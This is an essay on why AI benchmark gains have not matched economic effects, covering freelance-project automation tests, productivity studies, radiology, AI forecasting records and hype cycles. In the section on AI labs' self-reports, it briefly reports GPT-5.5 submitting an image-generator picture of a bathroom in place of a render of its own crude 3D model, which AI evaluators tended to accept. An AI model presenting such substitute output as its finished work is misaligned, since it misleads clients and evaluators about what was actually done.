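Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but increased the number of software releases, the versions that reach users, by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

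Both increases can be real because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it is 36% of the work, a share chosen to fit the figures, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (a 180% rise) without changing the rest. Each release then takes 0.64 + (0.36 ÷ 2.8) = 0.77 of the work it used to, so a team can finish 1.3 times as many. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, this team could finish only about 1.6 times as many releases, because somebody would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what users complained about.

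### Whole projects

Freelancers have to hand over a finished product, so their work is a harder test than writing code for colleagues to review. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects included animated advertisements, floor plans, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave the client's instructions and files to AI agents, models that can operate software and carry out a series of steps. Evaluators compared each result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's.

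In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average. Across all the agents, the evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the work and missing parts in 35.7%. Some mistakes were ones a junior freelancer would notice before sending the work, such as empty files, files that wouldn't open, and videos that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

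Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results from July 2026:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Better models don't account for all of this rise. The newer agents had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their work until they improved it. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend up to $150. Still, a real customer would also want Fable 5 to have good tools and a chance to correct mistakes.

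With a 15.8% success rate, trying the agent first may not save money. A client with a typical $200 project would avoid the freelancer's fee about one time in six, which is worth about $32 per attempt. Unless an attempt costs much less than the $150 limit, hiring the freelancer directly is cheaper, even before counting the time the client spends checking the agent's work. If the cost of an attempt fell to $10, trying the agent first would make sense for anyone who could check the result quickly.

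GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, far below the 83% that its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored against professionals on GDPval. The two tests cover different work. The documents in GDPval are what language models do best, whereas many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require an agent to inspect drawings, sound or video and notice what is wrong. GDPval is therefore more relevant to an employer who wants reports, and the Remote Labor Index to one who wants animated advertisements.

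Neither test covers a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on such tests to rise along with AI's usefulness, but warn that a high score would not mean full automation, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. The Remote Labor Index, for example, leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team.

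Time horizons don't carry over well either. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. In minutes, current models can finish some coding and digital art work that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a short piece of music.

On *Agents' Last Exam*, another test of professional work, the best model passed 45.9% of 122 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Its score was higher, at 77.4%, presumably because the score gives credit for partly finished work. A customer may care more about the pass rate, since an accountant would still have to correct a tax return that is three-quarters right.

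Research is harder to specify in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when the questions are their own.

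### Firms and jobs

If AI did most jobs nearly as well as people, we'd expect firms to adopt it quickly and earn more from it. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said yes to an older, narrower question about using AI to produce goods or services. Use is spreading, but a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot can count the same as one that has reorganised every department around AI.

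*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, even though a tiny effect counted. Some benefits may not show up as profit, for example if competitors all adopt the same tool and pass the savings on to customers.

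Economists disagree about whether AI has started to put people out of work. In a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their first paper, in 2025, put the gap at 13%. An effect could plausibly appear first among young workers, because employers often give them the well-defined tasks that AI does best, and a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

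Other explanations include the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, and technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic. Both would hurt young programmers whether or not AI could do their work. The Stanford economists tried to rule these out in their first paper by comparing workers within the same firm, since a firm in trouble should cut jobs that are exposed to AI and jobs that aren't alike. That comparison would not account for a firm that cut programmers in particular because it had hired too many of them.

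In Denmark, by contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) followed workers in 11 exposed occupations and found no effect on earnings or working hours, with data good enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. The records end before the latest agents appeared, and an average over all ages could hide a loss among beginners. The two findings are compatible if AI has so far mainly affected who gets hired. Even then, the hiring figures wouldn't prove that machines had matched the beginners who weren't hired, because employers may hold off on hiring when they expect AI to do the work soon.

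Freelancers should feel competition from AI early, since a client can drop them without notice. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have an interest in reporting good news, and larger AI projects don't help an illustrator whose clients now generate their own pictures.

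### The radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He was confident because the networks had improved so quickly at recognising images, as in the ImageNet contests.

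Medical results soon seemed to support him. Later that year, Google's program matched specialists at diagnosing eye disease from photographs. In 2017 Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford introduced CheXNet, a network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. They compared it with four radiologists on 420 X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. On a measure that rewards finding sick patients and avoiding false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low partly because the radiologists' opinions were the only standard of what was correct, and they often disagreed. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history or earlier scans, which they would normally consult.

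Demand for radiologists remained high after Hinton advised against training them. In an article for the magazine Works in Progress, Mousa (2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, and theirs was one of the best-paid specialties in medicine. By then, the American regulator had cleared more than 700 radiology software programs for hospitals to choose from.

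Mousa gives several reasons. Most of the programs look for one or a few conditions, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover what a radiologist might see on a scan. Their accuracy can fall at hospitals whose machines and patients differ from those in the training data. Radiologists in one study spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If a program did all the interpreting instantly, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many cases, and a hospital with the same number of patients might need fewer radiologists. But faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans, as happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images.

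Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his view of the technology, but his advice was about training people for a career. Narayanan and Mitchell treat his forecast as a typical case of an AI researcher who knew the benchmark well but had a poor understanding of the job.

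### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor developed this criticism into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy only as fast as people and organisations can change, probably over decades. They still consider AI important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. Benchmarks mainly measure progress in inventing methods.

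Their favourite comparison is with the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The software company that He and colleagues studied had similar trouble on a smaller scale. It had unlimited AI tools and an enthusiastic boss, but it took ten months to reach its target, and by then human review was under strain.

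Organisations cause only part of the gap between tests and work. The agents that delivered empty files were unreliable, and no reorganisation would have made a client accept their work. In METR's first trial, the AI lacked the developers' knowledge of their projects. Narayanan says such systems have no access to anything outside the environment they run in. A new employee would also start without this project knowledge, but could pick it up by asking colleagues and remembering the answers.

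These causes call for different remedies. Better models should make fewer mistakes, and a company can supply some of the missing context by giving an agent access to its files. When a task is only part of a job, as diagnosis is for doctors, someone also has to automate or reorganise the rest. Companies also have to find out for themselves what works. Narayanan points out that two companies can use the same model for the same purpose and get very different results, depending on their users, so a company can't just copy a competitor's success.

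The theory probably underestimates how easily language models can spread. Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild their workshops, while an office worker can open a chatbot on an existing computer. At the company that doubled its output, AI's share of pull requests rose from almost nothing to about 90% in just over a year. The theory fits hospitals and courts better, because a mistake there can kill someone or send them to prison, so regulators and professional bodies have good reason to slow adoption.

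### Is the gap only a delay?

Optimists reply that AI's performance at work lags behind its performance on tests but is already catching up. They have some good evidence. METR measured a slowdown among developers using AI, then found a probable time saving within about a year. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about eight months.

AI laboratories report even faster change in their own work. Anthropic (2026) says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person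 a few days.

All these figures are self-reported by companies that sell the models. Anthropic also used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude led, and such ratings may be too generous. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent to evaluate freelance projects, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the share that human evaluators accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. An evaluator could catch this only by opening the 3D model.

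The share of code that AI writes is also weak evidence of how much more a company produces. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of the code, a higher share than at Anthropic, yet their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Anthropic's engineers may get more from Claude because they know it better, but AI's 80% share of their code doesn't establish that. OpenAI's research intern still depends on people to choose its tasks, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

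The case for a delay between test results and changes at work is strongest in programming, where developers can test the machine's work automatically and have already changed their habits. It is weaker for jobs like radiology, where pay and the number of training posts rose during a decade of excellent test results. A hospital that wanted to employ fewer radiologists would need a program that can read almost any scan, and someone else to do the 64% of their work that isn't reading scans.

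## Have forecasters of AI been too optimistic or too cautious?

The usual reason for doubting today's claims about AI is that earlier claims failed. Simon and Minsky expected too much in the 1960s, and Hinton was wrong about radiologists in 2016. If AI forecasters always exaggerate, it makes sense to discount their new forecasts. Several groups have compared past forecasts with what happened, so we can check whether forecasters do exaggerate. Here, "optimist" means someone who expects fast progress, and many such people are afraid of it.

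### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known collection of forecasts concerns when machines will match human abilities in general. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions, 95 of them with dates. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range or the median answer to a survey. These years were often half a century apart.

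They tested two popular theories about such forecasts. One is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. This was false, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan. The other is that people always forecast AI about twenty years ahead, which is soon enough to be interesting but too late for anyone to hold them to it. This had some support, since 34 of the 95 forecasts were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The mathematician I. J. Good fits the pattern. According to Muehlhauser, he guessed in 1962 that machines would outdo human scientists by 1978, 16 years ahead, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, 24 years ahead.

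Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts looked like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The column they took to identify experts recorded whether a forecast rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore counted as an expert in some rows and a non-expert in others. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters properly, 54% of forecasts from people working on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense, because people who think general AI is a century away are unlikely to spend their careers on it.

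The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser examined a related set of 65 forecasts by individuals and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), futurists who knew each other through mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). One of the futurists had co-founded the institute whose contractors assembled the collection. A cluster of forecasts at around twenty years may therefore reflect the views of one social circle more than those of forecasters in general.

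Fifteen of the 95 forecasts had already failed by 2012, all because they were too optimistic. Until someone builds a human-level machine, that is the only way a forecast can be proven wrong. Someone who predicted 2100 may be just as wrong, but nobody can prove it yet. We therefore can't learn from such a collection whether forecasters are more often too optimistic or too cautious. To find out, we need forecasts about events that have happened, or about quantities on a fixed date.

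### Scores that rose too fast

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June 2022. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems that his own group had released. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems, and at least one person had told the group that the test was pointless because it was far too hard for machines.

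*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts with the results. The forecasters had expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, they had expected 57.1%, and the best score was 68%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had thought their forecasts for MATH were too high.

The size of the MATH error was partly luck. The model Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its results came out on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been one day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too optimistic. But the forecasters had clearly misjudged what was possible. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a separate team with a good track record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by then.

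On one of the four benchmarks, though, progress was somewhat slower than the forecasters had expected. That benchmark measured whether image-recognition programs could cope with pictures altered to fool them.

The next year's forecasts were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU, and both results fell well within the range he had expected (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Forecasters on the website Metaculus did slightly better than he did, but the paid professionals were again much too low on MMLU. Armstrong and Sotala had argued that experts predict badly when they get no feedback. People who forecast benchmarks get feedback within a year, whereas Good had to wait 16 years to check his forecast for 1978.

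### What the experts missed

The grantmaker Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised nearly everyone, including researchers in the field. Some of her evidence is what people said afterwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, for example, said he had expected anything remotely like a human mind to be hundreds of years away. Such statements are weak evidence on their own, because people who weren't surprised had less reason to say anything.

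Surveys are better evidence because they record forecasts before the outcomes are known. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. In 2023 Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no bias in either direction, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late. Cotra notes that games and robotics had advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, and language and programming faster.

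When AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022, the researchers did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than they predicted and none later. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years. They also predicted that machines would not play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, but the judges thought one had reached that level in 2019.

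Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current date. Someone who always answers "in about seven years" would have been right in 2016 about a task that machines managed in 2023, but about six years off in 2022. If he is right, the first survey's accuracy was partly luck. His figures partly support him. Over the six years between the surveys, the median forecast moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

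Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, did no better on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The AI specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups had also been too cautious about MATH, MMLU and a reading test.

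Forecasters were wrong again in late 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the best AI score on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two, so the 2026 forecast was off by about three problems. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one.

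AI may now forecast as well as superforecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably caught up on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline dates from 2024. The objection is fair, since the superforecasters haven't competed on the newer questions, but Cowen's guess still looks much better than Silver's.

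### The forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were therefore much more optimistic than most of the public.

| Subject | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
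| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

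The median forecast of scores was close twice, too low twice and too high once. These forecasters had learned to expect fast progress and no longer underestimated it by much.

Although these forecasters were among the people most enthusiastic about AI, their largest error was to underestimate revenue. This was partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of them also expected revenue only to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, and revenue rose nearly fivefold.

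### Cars, code and office workers

Forecasts about AI's effects on daily life have a worse reputation, largely because of driverless cars. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened, but Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, with a fleet in the low thousands.

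Promises about self-driving cars were roughly right about what a car could do but greatly overstated how many there would be. A company that has made its cars safe in Phoenix still has to deal with other cities' weather, streets and regulators, and buy and maintain every car.

In a more recent example, Sam Altman of OpenAI forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades this forecast as missed. The website is unsigned and its grades are its own judgments, but this one seems fair if "join the workforce" means doing an employee's job, because the best agent of October 2025 failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

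Of the five forecasts the site has settled, four missed. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so it will find more failures than a random sample would. It also counts a forecast that comes true late as a miss. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made one of the four, predicting that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By spring 2026, AI was writing about that much at the software company He and colleagues studied, and nearly as much at Anthropic, by Anthropic's own count. Amodei was wrong about the date, but anyone who dismissed his forecast as company exaggeration would have been poorly prepared for 2026.

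Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is less critical of the companies. He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so the result suits him, although he also says his own forecasts were too slow. A delay of up to a year can ruin a firm that borrowed money based on the original date, though it matters little to someone choosing a career.

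### Which way are the dates moving?

In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the expected date of human-level AI has moved earlier, whereas it would move later every year if AI were always the same distance away. The median researcher in 2016 expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The median was 2047 and then 2042 in later surveys.

However, these dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2016 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is nearly the same question, and the median answer was 2138. That is 77 years later than 2061, a gap about four times as large as the change from 2061 to 2042. Most respondents had probably never worked out an answer before the survey.

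Between 2025 and July 2026, the expected date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus moved later, to August 2028, even though models improved quickly. The question's criteria may explain this. A single system has to pass a university entrance test, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game, pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges, so great progress in mathematics and programming might not bring the date any closer.

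By contrast, both experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had within nine months raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

*AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, is among the most aggressive detailed forecasts published. It describes machines taking over all programming and then advancing far beyond human ability during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted speed. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take 16 months.

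They were judging their own work, and the result depends on how they average. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping predictions by subject, raised the earlier figure from about 65% to between 75% and 84%. By either method the scenario was too optimistic, but much less so than its critics might have expected. Early progress at three-quarters of the predicted speed doesn't show that the rest of the scenario will follow, because the later chapters depend on AI speeding up its own development.

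Cotra's 2020 model may instead have been too cautious. She estimated how much computation training a human-level machine would take, partly by comparison with the brain, and how soon that much would be available. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander calls it about twenty years too late. But no such machine exists yet, so he is judging her forecast by newer ones, which may also be wrong.

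### Scores and effects

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as pessimists predict. If he is right, forecasters should raise their estimates of test scores and lower their estimates of practical effects. The examples so far seem to support him, since forecasters were too cautious about MATH and the olympiad but too optimistic about robotaxis and the replacement of radiologists.

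But different people made the two kinds of forecast. Most of the cautious predictions about scores came from professional forecasters and academics, who had nothing to sell, while many of the bold predictions about effects came from company leaders, who needed customers and investors. The pattern could therefore reflect who made the forecasts as much as what they were forecasting. To separate the two explanations, we need the same people to forecast both scores and effects.

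*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checks forecasts on 69 settled questions from a tournament with cash prizes. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the share prices of technology companies, though that could be chance. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are good indicators of AI progress, since many of the supercomputers in the questions, for example, run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT had much effect.

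So there is little evidence that forecasters with nothing to sell have been too optimistic about AI's economic effects, and Epoch's revenue figure directly contradicts that idea. People who expected AI to disappoint commercially in 2025 were wrong. Revenue doesn't prove that AI is useful, though, since a firm can pay for it and get little from it, and most respondents to McKinsey's survey saw no effect on profit.

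The record better fits a narrower version of Patel's claim, that forecasters tend to be too optimistic when an effect requires many organisations to buy equipment, obtain permission or rearrange their work. Selling subscriptions requires much less of this, so revenue could grow quickly while hospitals kept training radiologists. The same tendency appears outside AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected plants to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, because somebody has to finance and build each plant.

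### What past hype can prove

People who cite history against AI forecasts tend to treat all forecasts alike. Simon's failed prediction in the 1960s is a reason to distrust a company leader who says that machines will replace most office workers within two years, because that forecast also assumes that employers will act as soon as the technology permits. It is a poor reason to doubt that models will reach a particular test score by next year, and since 2021 people who doubted forecasts of that kind have usually been wrong.

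Forecasting scores well doesn't make someone a reliable guide to everything else either. The journalist Dylan Matthews dismissed worries about advanced AI in 2015. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) explains why he now trusts the community that took them seriously. He mentions a 2024 forecast that AI investment would reach $520 billion in 2026, when the actual total was on course for $650 to $700 billion. But companies invest in the hope of an effect, so the amount they spend doesn't show whether AI has had one. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between how accurate people were about the near future and what they believed about AI's long-term dangers.

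The next error may not resemble the last one. Researchers' errors in the 2016 survey were evenly balanced between optimism and caution, but in 2022 they were far too cautious. Forecasters in 2025 were nearly right about scores because they had seen several years of surprises and allowed for another. If enough people make that allowance and progress slows, their forecasts will be too high.

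## Could this boom collapse even if the machines are good?

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 because cheaper computers could run the same software, so investors can lose money in a boom even when the machines work. Many people expect AI to follow Gartner's hype cycle, with a crash first and everyday use afterwards.

### Do technologies follow a hype cycle?

Gartner describes five stages in the cycle. It starts with an innovation trigger, an event such as a product launch that gets people talking. At the peak of inflated expectations, more people use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof. In the trough of disillusionment, the excitement wears off, and early users report poor performance and low returns. Practical uses then spread gradually along the slope of enlightenment until the technology reaches the plateau of productivity.

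Gartner published its first hype cycle chart in 1995. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of them in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), after failing to find anyone else who had. Speech recognition looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature, and "emergent computing" disappeared from public discussion. Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's databases for hype cycles in *The hype cycle model* (2016) and found inconsistencies in its reports. They proposed building the idea of a peak, a disappointment and a recovery into other models of how technologies develop.

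The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If so, only about half of all technologies enter the trough, since the four in ten that recover make up a fifth of the total. Cloud computing, for example, spread without a bust, while carbon nanotubes never recovered from theirs.

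*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites an opposite result from a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja, in which most of the 151 technologies studied went through all five stages. It is hard to say which result is right, because Gartner's charts record its analysts' judgments and nobody has an independent measure of expectations.

Where AI sits on the hype cycle also depends on what analysts call it. In June 2024 Gartner wrote that generative AI had passed the peak, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. A year and a half later Senator thought it was still approaching the peak. For 2026 Gartner placed generative AI in the trough, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*, but its own *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* put AI agents at the peak.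 In September 2026 Gartner's Japanese branch also put "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, at the peak, according to ITmedia's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期” 2026年、「過度な期待」のピークにある5項目とは？*. Agents and frontier AI are largely the same language models that are behind generative AI, under newer names.

The trough isn't an AI winter either, since spending on a technology can rise while customers are disappointed in it. When Gartner put generative AI in the trough, it also forecast that worldwide spending on AI would grow by 49.5% in 2026, to $2.7 trillion. That total is very broad and includes devices and consulting services.

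AI has had only three earlier booms to generalise from. All three ended with a loss of funding, but if each had an even chance of ending that way, all three would do so one time in eight. They also weren't independent, since the first two overlapped and relied on some of the same American agencies. And the evidence for a general AI winter in the 1970s is weak.

### Senator's three endings

Senator compares the present boom in more detail with the earlier case of expert systems and finds an important difference in the hardware. In the 1980s, makers produced special AI computers in small numbers and sold most of them to research laboratories. Now some of the richest companies in the world supply AI hardware, and it works alongside their other computing equipment. A cheaper general-purpose machine is therefore less likely to put all of them out of business, though a cheaper AI chip could still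 hurt companies that make more expensive ones.

He also blames researchers for part of the earlier collapse. AI specialists were so scarce in the 1980s that they expected to choose among sponsors, and he suspects this attitude put off people who might later have funded their work.

In his view a boom can end in three ways:

- **Disillusionment:** expectations were unrealistic, people notice, and money for both business and research dries up.
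- **Realism:** the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can do, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
- **Explosion:** the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world.

Senator classifies expert systems as a case of disillusionment and the internet as a case of explosion. He thinks realism is the most likely outcome for language models, and admits that he also hopes for it.

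One boom can end in several of the ways on this list at once. The internet transformed the world, but the NASDAQ fell by more than three-quarters along the way, and investors who had bought at the top were disillusioned. Many companies that sold expert systems failed, while database makers quietly absorbed the systems' rules, as in Senator's realistic ending. His categories work better when we apply them separately to the technology, to research and to investors.

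### Who pays, and who uses it

Haigh's comparison of the two eras in Communications of the ACM helps with that. Some of his contrasts are:

| | Twentieth-century AI | Twenty-first-century AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Mostly academic | Mostly commercial |
| Money | Government | Investors |
| Use | Rare outside the laboratory | Wide, on big technology companies' platforms |
| Critics' complaint | Empty hype | Too powerful, biased and controlled by a few companies |

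So many investors fund the present boom that no committee could end it by itself. But investors watch each other, and thousands can sell in the same week, whereas a government programme usually keeps its funding until the end of the budget year.

Wide use gives the present boom some protection that the early field lacked. A company with paying customers can keep running its existing models even if it can't afford to train better ones. Programmers can also add AI to their own software without knowing much about how it works, because companies offer the methods as ready-made tools and services. In the 1980s, a customer that lost its only AI specialist could also lose the use of its system.

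Research may be less safe from a collapse than before. Senator notes that language models need so much equipment that researchers have moved from universities to companies, and Haigh writes that most leading technology companies now fund only work directly connected to products. If investors withdrew, the laboratories that make most of the advances would lose funding. Universities and governments could keep research going, as they did in the 1990s, but they couldn't replace budgets of this size.

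### Spending and revenue

The main figures differ in how far we can trust them:

| | Amount | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in expert systems | About $1 billion a year | 1985 | Estimate |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $410 billion | 2025 | Compiled from company results |
| Capital spending planned by the same four | About $725 billion | 2026 | Company plans, counted after first-quarter results |
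| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $20 billion | 2025 | Its finance chief |
| | Over $40 billion | August 2026 | Press report |
| | Nearly $70 billion | September 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| | $50 billion | December 2026 | Investment blog |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | Over $65 billion | July 2026 | One unnamed source |

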